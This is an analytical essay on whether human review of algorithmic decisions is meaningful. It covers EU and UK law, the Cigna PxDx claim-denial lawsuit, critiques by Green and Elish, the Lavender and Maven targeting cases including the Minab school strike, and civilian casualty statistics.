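Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. There are exceptions, for example where the person has explicitly consented, but the organisation must then usually let them contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Because of the word "solely", an organisation could seemingly avoid the article by having an employee sign whatever the machine produced.

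The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

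After SCHUFA, the test is how much the machine's output determines the result, and a person with formal authority at the end of the process may not be enough. The judges gave no figure for how "strongly" a decision must rely on the score. A lender that follows 97% of scores might have staff who accept any score, or careful staff and a good model. The ruling also concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so applying it to a review queue inside a single organisation takes some inference.

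Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act also relaxes the limits on automation. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about solely automated decisions and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. The change does not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

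The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on its draft guidance to the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the draft says a reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks. Designing the system does not count as human involvement, because that work is finished before any real decision about a person. An organisation that relies on staff to write rules and check samples would therefore normally be making solely automated decisions, however good its supervision. The law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

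The ICO's older advice, *Human review*, is more practical. It lists what reviewers need, including relevant qualifications, training, a manageable caseload, time for each task, and enough independence to influence senior managers. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers plant misleading information to find out whether reviewers think for themselves. Lawyers can measure a review process against these conditions. Whatever its job descriptions said, the running example's team of 20 would struggle to meet the caseload condition with 17.5 seconds for each flag.

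The Digital Services Act regulates the appeal more strictly than the first decision. A platform may remove a post with no human involved, but under Article 20(6) it must decide a complaint about the removal under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. "Supervision" is open to interpretation, since a platform might let software propose the outcome of each complaint and have a person confirm it. Staff could feasibly read every complaint. At two minutes each, the 165 million appeals would take 5.5 million hours, which is the work of about 1,800 full-time reviewers over two years across all the platforms. TikTok alone had more than twice that many moderators covering the EU in early 2026.

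Article 14 of the AI Act mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches camera footage for a wanted person's face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule where it would be disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, the fields where officials most often use such software.

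A second verifier, like a second reader of a mammogram, helps only to the extent that the two people make different mistakes. If both look at the same blurred image and the same similarity score, they may well make the same mistakes.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers biometric identification and the other uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk.

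### Cigna's 1.2 seconds a claim

A lawsuit against the American health insurer Cigna tests how little a reviewer can do before the law treats the decision as the machine's. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported from company documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and when the two did not match, company doctors signed the denials in batches (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023, *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them*). A former Cigna doctor said the work took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

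At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours, the full-time work of about 34 doctors for those two months.

Patients sued in July 2023, seeking to represent everyone whose claims Cigna had denied this way. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and California law allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care on that ground. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which each side sets out its case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says the process, known as PxDx, sped up the approval of covered services, and that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. According to Cigna, directors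 could work quickly because experts had already written the policies from published research. Cigna also says that patients received a letter with the reason and instructions for appealing, and that directors would overturn a denial if an appeal showed that the care was necessary.

The defence is somewhat persuasive if the doctor only has to check whether a diagnosis code appears on a list, which hardly takes two minutes. But the software has already made that comparison. To catch mistakes caused by a mistyped code or an unusual medical history, the doctor would need to read the patient's file. Relying on appeals to catch them moves the work to patients, and former employees told Rucker and colleagues that Cigna knew many would pay the bill rather than fight it.

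The main ruling so far is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, which Judge Dale Drozd issued on 31 March 2025. Cigna read its plans as letting an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd rejected that reading because it conflicted with the plain language of the plan. On the California claim, he found that, as alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

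At that stage a judge must accept the patients' factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that the doctors worked this way. Drozd also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. The remaining claims were that Cigna had breached its duty to administer the plans as written and had broken California's rules on who may deny care.

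No court had ruled on the facts by late August 2026. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and two of the original six patients remained as named plaintiffs. Both sides asked the court to set 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

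### Green's argument against oversight rules

The Cigna judge treated hurried review as a breach of a promise. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the promise itself can do harm. Green surveyed 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and the strictest ask for meaningful human input.

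He finds that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong or judging when to depart from it. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms acceptable. A government that would face resistance if it let software decide benefit claims alone can say that a person makes the final decision. Agencies and vendors gain a false sense of security, and they can blame lower-level staff when something goes wrong.

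For example, Michigan's unemployment agency could truthfully have said that staff took part in thousands of its fraud findings, but it was not their job to change the wage-averaging rule that caused most of the errors.

Under Green's proposal, governments could still use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not start using the algorithm until it had approval. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it even with a person in charge.

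### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can bear the moral and legal responsibility despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

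One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had given them little practice.

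Review queues also record the name of the moderator or analyst who made each decision, but not the names of the people who chose the model, the threshold and the staffing level. A reviewer who approves a wrong flag after 17.5 seconds has made a mistake, but the threshold and staffing level left so little time that a mistake was likely.

### Replies to Green and Elish

Some scholars reply that Green compares algorithms with an ideal instead of with the officials they assist. Solove and Matsumi set out this view in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024) before disputing it. Cass Sunstein, for example, argues that algorithms treat like cases alike and can counteract the mental shortcuts that lead people astray. Orly Lobel expects them to help detect discrimination. If the software is better than the unaided official, a reviewer who mostly agrees with it does little damage. The Wisconsin Supreme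 Court used a related argument in 2016, when a defendant objected to a risk score in his sentencing. It held that the score merely gave the judge "more complete information".

Solove and Matsumi answer that machines decide differently from people, and that adding a score can change the decision itself. They worry that a score draws attention to whatever can be counted and away from moral questions and individual circumstances. They agree with Green that people often review algorithmic output badly. Their essay is mainly about decisions that involve value judgments, such as sentencing, and applies less to a card payment, where the question is whether the customer made it.

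The evidence from review queues supports a narrower claim than Green's. Reviewers perform poorly when they have seconds per case, see the machine's answer first or lack the information that would reveal the error. In other conditions they help. In the running example, a team that catches only half of the wrong flags still spares 9,900 people a day from a wrong action. If the organisation also published the half it missed, calling this a false sense of security would be odd. This is compatible with Green's proposal that agencies show their oversight works before they rely on it.

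His remedy has limits. Approval before launch concerns a system's general merits, so a person it treats wrongly still needs someone who can correct the case. The evidence also goes out of date as models, caseloads and offenders change after approval. And he writes about government agencies, whereas an insurer or a platform has no obvious public body to approve its algorithm. A regulator or court would have to do that, usually after the harm has occurred.

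Elish describes a recurring pattern in accidents but does not claim to measure how often it occurs. Sometimes the company or its executives are blamed instead of the operators. The Cigna plaintiffs sued the company and not its doctors, and FinCEN fined a former U.S. Bank executive rather than the investigators who left alerts unread. Operators can also deserve blame. A doctor who signs 50 denials with one click still has a professional duty, even when staffing is low, and a rule that always excused the person at the end of the process would remove a reason to refuse. Deciding who is to blame in a particular case requires facts about the conditions in which the person worked.

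### What a record needs to contain

A log that holds only the reviewer's name, the decision and the date makes the reviewer look responsible for a mistake, whatever its real cause. To trace responsibility, an organisation needs to record more about each decision and about the choices managers made beforehand.

| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Evidence on screen and files opened | Whether the reviewer had the fact that contradicted the flag |
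| Time spent, and how many cases one click decided | Whether the reviewer could have used that fact |
| Score, threshold, model version, and whether the reviewer saw the score before judging | Whether the machine was wrong and whether the reviewer followed it |
| Decision and reason, for acceptances as well as rejections | What the reviewer believed at the time |
| Who set the threshold, caseload and staffing, when and why | Who created the working conditions |

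A short log would look the same for three customers whose accounts a bank wrongly closed, even if different people were at fault. In the first case, a fuller log shows that the analyst had 15 minutes, opened the payment history and ignored a long record of identical honest payments, so the analyst is mainly responsible. In the second, the history was one click away, but the analyst had 17 seconds because a manager had lowered the flagging threshold without adding staff. In the third, the analyst read everything carefully, but the file contained another customer's transactions, so the fault lies with whoever maintains the data.

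The ICO advises organisations to log every override with the reason for it, and to record reviewers' decisions and what they considered in reaching them. A log of overrides alone omits the cases where a reviewer agreed with the machine, which is where automation bias occurs. The regulator also asks organisations to document accuracy targets, tolerances and sampling methods, and to report test results to senior managers, who would then find it harder to claim that they did not know the results.

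The AI Act's logging rules illustrate the gap that Elish describes. For remote biometric identification, the logs must record when the system was in use, the database it searched, the input that produced the match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. They need not record how long the verifiers had, what they thought or who set the match threshold. A log with only the required items would name the two people closest to the mistake and nobody above them, though an investigator might find the missing information in other documents.

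Software can capture most of these entries automatically. Reviewers have to write the reasons themselves, which takes time, and under pressure they will paste the same sentence every time. Timings can also mislead. A case left open during a coffee break looks carefully considered, and reviewers who know that managers check timings may leave easy cases open. Fifty decisions with the same timestamp are stronger evidence that the cases weren't reviewed individually.

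People who may have to answer for a decision have a reason to keep it out of the record. U.S. Bank ended its below-threshold tests because it was short of staff. Its minutes left out that reason, but emails and memos about staffing survived, and prosecutors built much of their account on them. Organisations can reduce this risk by having the system automatically log every change to a threshold or caseload, with the name of the person who approved it, and by storing a copy of the log where the managers concerned cannot edit it.

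The affected person also needs access to part of the record. Randall Rentsch, a remaining Cigna plaintiff, had received a denial letter indicating that PxDx had processed his claim, but he says he learned what that meant only from ProPublica's article. Cigna had denied the claim in February 2018, more than five years before the lawsuit, and argued that he had sued too late. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, lost the right to challenge the algorithm. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that the company had no such letter for her or two other plaintiffs. They suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of the algorithm, but they had no records of their own to show it.

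## What is known of target review at high volume

Hospitals, platforms and banks release at least some records of their reviewers' work, but armed forces release very little about target review. What the public knows comes mainly from official statements, leaks from a Pentagon inquiry, anonymous testimony and company claims. Officials speak on the record but seldom publish evidence that others can check. Leakers have usually seen the inquiry's findings, but they choose what to pass on. Anonymous witnesses may have done the work themselves, but outsiders cannot question them. Companies know their own software well but have a commercial reason to defend it.

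### Lavender's list of 37,000

Lavender is the program that Israeli military intelligence reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, describes it using accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to a summary by Fortune (2024), the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of a set of characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names.

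The officers said that in the early stages of the war the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require reviewers to find out why the program had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one officer said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each name before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

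Abraham reported that the approval followed a test in which intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. The Israeli news site Ynetnews described the same test and the approval for extensive use that followed, but it was retelling the officers' account.

### What 90% means for such a list

The "90% accuracy" figure for Lavender almost certainly refers to the people it marked rather than everyone it scored, which makes it an estimate of precision. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, so a 10% error rate across all of them would mean about 220,000 mistakes. At most 37,000 of those could be wrong names on the list, so the program would have had to miss more than 180,000 militants, far more than any serious estimate of the armed groups' size.

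At 90% precision, 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. The 95% confidence interval, calculated as in the earlier section on sampling, is about 2,600 to 5,100 wrong names if the sample contained 300 names, and about 2,800 to 4,800 if it contained 500. From a sample of several hundred, the officers who approved the list could tell that it probably contained thousands of mistakes.

The number of wrongly marked people the army attacked is not public. Abraham's sources also described a tool called Where's Daddy?. According to The Conversation, it alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to their family, so marking one person wrongly could lead to several deaths.

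The true precision may have been lower than 90%, depending on what the checkers counted as correct. According to Fortune, the data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers. If the checkers defined Hamas membership as broadly, they would have counted a wrongly marked rescue worker as a correct identification. Membership of an organisation also does not settle whether someone is a lawful target, which is a question for target validation.

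One officer described constant pressure to supply more targets, according to Ynetnews. If staff lowered the score threshold to lengthen the list, the 90% figure would no longer apply.

The reported pace explains how a small staff could get through so many names:

| Time per name | Hours for 37,000 names | Days for a team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1.5 |
| 2 minutes | 1,233 | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 132 |

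Checking that a person is male removes very few mistakes. If one in 20 of the wrongly marked people were a woman, the check would remove 185 names and leave 3,515 wrong ones, raising precision from 90% to about 90.5%.

A reviewer who trusted the 90% figure would also need strong evidence to reject a name. The odds that a marked person was a militant would start at 9 to 1, so the reviewer would need evidence nine times as common among civilians as among militants to bring them down to even. Even odds would still be a very lax standard for a decision to kill. The reviewer would have to open the intelligence file to find evidence that strong, and 20 seconds is too short for that.

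### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected the account in a written response to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said the result was not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions, and staff to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm case by case. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

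The IDF and the officers disagree about what Lavender does. Their accounts of review conflict less directly, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts of review could be accurate if staff ignored the directives. The IDF's response does not include a list size, error rate or time per name that outsiders could compare with the officers' figures.

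The IDF has been more open about volume. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a legal commentary that compares the two accounts, observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database quotes an earlier IDF statement acknowledging "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

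The officers' testimony is specific, and several of them criticised work they had taken part in, both of which count in its favour. But the officers are anonymous, and an official denial contradicts their account. The Guardian's similar report relies on the same six people, so it adds no independent witnesses. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

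### Maven's pace in the Iran campaign

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Its staff used the Maven Smart System to plan. The fullest account of their work is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which draws on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation of one of those strikes.

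In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, which included assessing how each target fitted the operation's objectives. People involved in the investigation said that before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. The claim, which comes from a leaked inquiry, is about preparing lists. It is not evidence that anyone reviewed a target in minutes, let alone in 86 seconds, because most fixed sites go onto target lists long before a war.

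Compiling target lists faster shifts the bottleneck to the people who check the intelligence. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to confirm that a fixed site is still what its file describes. Checking 1,000 sites would take 4,000 hours, or a full week for 82 analysts working seven hours a day. Software that compiles the list in minutes saves none of that time. In 2016, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended vetting about 20 candidates a session. At that pace, 1,000 targets would fill 50 sessions.

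Maven's role in particular strikes is hard to establish. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), based on a joint investigation with Airwars, names a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as the first civilian killed in strikes that officials acknowledged had used AI. But Central Command later said it "did not know" about AI's role. Unless the command logs what the software contributed to each target, nobody can calculate an error rate for the targets it helped select.

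### The school at Minab

The first day's targets included the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and US intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, but the site was still classified as military when it was targeted.

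Some US analysts noticed changes to the site. One detected them in 2019 and logged remarks about them, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Los Angeles Times. The remarks went into a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting.

In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Central Command's staff wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on the list. Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, into Maven, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day.

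Some of the staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on a target. The officials who described the investigation said this was part of an over-reliance on the software, but that it was unclear why staff expected this. A reviewer who believes the software has already checked the age of a record has little reason to check it again.

The Pentagon also had specialists who looked for civilians near proposed targets. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these civilian harm mitigation units, cutting several teams by about 90% to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command's team went from 10 people to one. No one on that team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.

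Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds on 28 February, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

Under US doctrine, this was a vetting error, which lawyers and commanders could not have noticed from the file alone. Adding reviewers who work from the same record would not help much either, just as a second mammogram reader adds little if both readers miss the same cancers. The civilian-harm team might have made different mistakes from the other reviewers, because its work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. The officials could not say whether its review would have raised doubts about the school.

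The evidence for this sequence varies in strength. Anyone can examine the commercial satellite images. The claims about the staff's expectations of Maven and the missing review come from anonymous officials, who said they faced limits on what they could share. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports the same causes but attributes them to Bloomberg's investigation, so it is not independent confirmation.

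### Was the software to blame?

Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information that goes into Maven. They added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

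*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) made the wider case in March, before the officials had described the investigation. Its unnamed sources, including former military officials, said the target had probably come from a list people had compiled over decades. They said analysts had failed to notice changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it.

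His sources also said that human reviewers normally look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison at Minab. The procedure has a weakness, because the software looks for changes only after a person has suspected one.

Albergotti and the officials agree that people created and kept the outdated record, but differ on whether the software contributed afterwards. The officials say that Maven did not misidentify the school, but that it sped up work based on the bad record and that some staff trusted it to catch errors it was not built to catch. This is compatible with Palantir's statement about its contract. It also makes whether a human or an AI was at fault less important than who was supposed to check how old the information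 was. The leaked accounts do not identify anyone with that task.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. No figures support this claim, and an outside test would have to measure how many outdated records the functions miss as well as how many they find. If staff already trusted Maven to do this when it could not, they may now trust its imperfect checks too much.

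Jack Shanahan was the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that the system grew out of. He told Albergotti there was a risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review".

### The UN finding and the unreleased report

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran concluded that the United States had breached its duty to take every feasible step to check whether the site was a military target, and said this "went beyond negligence". According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike and another on the same day amounted to war crimes. The published finding is easier to scrutinise than a leak, but it is not a court's verdict, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The Defense Department declined to comment on the finding.

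The Pentagon's own report would be the best evidence of how staff reviewed the target. Officials said it had been nearly complete for several months, but in mid-October 2026 it was still unreleased. The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, though no final decision had been made. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

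Congress was considering ways to force its release. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft had similar language. The House deadline would start only when the investigation was complete, so it would not limit how long the report could remain "all but complete".

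### An experiment on trust in AI

The leaks do not explain why Central Command's staff expected so much of Maven. An experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), suggests one possibility. They asked members of the public in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants gave an answer, might then receive a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

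People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, participants' self-confidence and the description of the system's reliability also affected whether they switched.

If the same pattern holds among military staff, a short introduction to a new system could make them trust it more without teaching them where it fails. The experiment cannot establish this, because its participants were ordinary adults who faced no consequences for a wrong answer. The researchers also did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so some other trait may explain part of the pattern. Trained analysts, like experienced radiologists, also have their own evidence to weigh against the machine's.

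### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is a single case, and a single case cannot show whether software raises or lowers civilian harm overall. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars analysis that appeared in November with The Intercept, looked for an answer in Somalia. The date that divides the comparison comes from the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on Project Maven reports that US forces there began using its computer vision in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results, to which the rate of deaths per strike has been added here:

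| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths were therefore due to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher toll per strike.

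Even the higher rate may be due to chance. One in seven is about nine of 64 strikes, and one in five is about 31 of 153. If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large between the two rates would appear roughly one time in four.

The rules for strikes also changed at almost the same time. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* describes how President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017. Before then, US forces could generally target only members of the armed group al-Shabaab whom they judged a threat to the United States. Afterwards they could target anyone they deemed a member. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept adds that the old rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and that more junior commanders could now approve strikes. Looser rules alone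 could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike.

Adjusting for the number of strikes would not isolate Maven's effect on deaths, because Maven's goals include finding more targets. Any deaths in additional strikes that the software led to are part of that effect. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so nobody outside can tell whether the software led to some of the additional strikes or the new rules led to all of them.

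The count of deaths is also uncertain. The Intercept reported in *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (February 2020) that Airwars had found between 71 and 139 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while the US military acknowledged two. The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for only four of those years, so Airwars must have added or reclassified cases since. If investigators documented later strikes more thoroughly than earlier ones, better records would account for some of the rise.

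Shabibi found no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it had reduced harm, but he did not claim to have proved that it increased harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures from Somalia to support this. If researchers had a list of the strikes that used Maven, they could compare them with other strikes in the same months under the same rules. They would still need to know whether commanders had used the software for harder targets.

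Early versions of the software were unreliable in unfamiliar places. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, quotes The Intercept as saying that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30%. That figure comes from Manson's book and refers to new terrain with uncertain conditions. It may not apply to Somalia, where Maven's developers had collected the drone footage they first used to train the models.

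Detecting an object correctly is also only part of vetting. In 2019, during the US raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat, who was going home with two friends, lost his right arm, and both friends died. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review.

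## Which civilian practices carry over to target vetting and which do not

Military staff could accept the civilian findings on queues, fatigue and automation bias but doubt that they apply to targeting. Nobody can undo a strike, the people it hits cannot appeal, and the attacker seldom learns who they were. Opponents hide, armed forces keep results secret, and people can die because of delay. Most of these conditions also exist in some civilian fields, often in a milder form, so the nearest civilian case suggests how each one affects review.

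### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Cancer screening programmes also make mistakes that they cannot reverse, but their most dangerous mistake is to dismiss a correct flag, because a missed cancer can kill. A programme can call a woman back on fairly weak evidence because a false alarm usually ends with a clear test. In targeting, approving a wrong flag can kill civilians, so weak evidence is a reason to reject the flag.

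An instant bank transfer is a closer comparison, because the bank can hold it while someone checks. Targeting staff can also put a reversible step before the strike, such as another drone flight over the site. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017), a New York Times investigation of the American-led air war against ISIS in Iraq, reports that aircraft sometimes fired warning shots so that people could leave a building before the attack.

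Requiring two people to approve each target lets fewer wrong targets through, but the force also passes up more real ones. The same trade-off occurs in medical screening when two readers must both flag a case. A screening programme could not accept the extra misses, but a force can often return to a fixed site once someone has settled the doubt.

### People who cannot appeal

People flagged as military targets cannot appeal, and neither can customers whom a bank secretly reports for money laundering, so in both settings the organisation has to look for its own mistakes.

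Survivors of a strike can complain afterwards. In September 2015 coalition aircraft bombed the Mosul house of Basim Razzo, an account manager, and his brother's house next door. The strikes killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted a video of the attack and described the buildings as a car-bomb factory. In February 2016 Razzo took a nine-page dossier to the US embassy in Baghdad, which passed the case to a military attorney, who replied that there was no way to prove American involvement.

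According to Khan and Gopal, the coalition had concluded in October 2015 that it had probably killed civilians there. It left the deaths out of its public count because of what a spokesman called "an administrative oversight". In March 2017 an army lawyer offered Razzo $15,000, which he refused as an insult. He also wanted a document certifying that he did not belong to ISIS, because Iraqi authorities might still treat him as a suspect.

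No appeal could have brought back Razzo's family, but a working claims office could have corrected the record about him and told the targeting staff about their mistake much sooner. The number of complaints would not show the error rate, because most survivors would find it harder to be heard than Razzo did. He spoke fluent English and had American contacts, and the coalition still took 17 months to write to him.

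### Finding out who was there

Banks, like armed forces, can lack ground truth, because they seldom learn what became of a money-laundering report. But investigators who visit a strike site can often find out what stood there. The coalition did not routinely send investigators, citing access and security. Its staff instead studied aerial video and compared allegations with a log of strikes.

Khan and Gopal chose three areas of northern Iraq that government forces had retaken from ISIS: the centres of the towns of Shura and Qaiyara, and the Aden neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. They visited all 103 sites hit from the air while ISIS was in control, using satellite images to avoid missing any. They left out damage from demolitions and ground fighting. At each site they interviewed witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments, weapons and ISIS literature. They also mapped where ISIS members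 had lived, and confirmed every reported death with local officials, health workers or security forces.

To separate coalition strikes from Iraqi ones, they gave air force analysts the coordinates of all 103 sites to compare with the coalition's log.

| Strikes | Number | Killed civilians | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 103 | about one in five | about 20% |
| Within 600 metres of a logged coalition strike | 65 | 15 | 23% |
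| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All coalition strikes in Iraq, by its own count | over 14,000 | 89 | 0.6% |

One in five is 31 times the official rate. With a sample of only 30, the true share for strikes like these could be between 10% and 37% by Wilson's method. Even 10% would be about 15 times the official rate.

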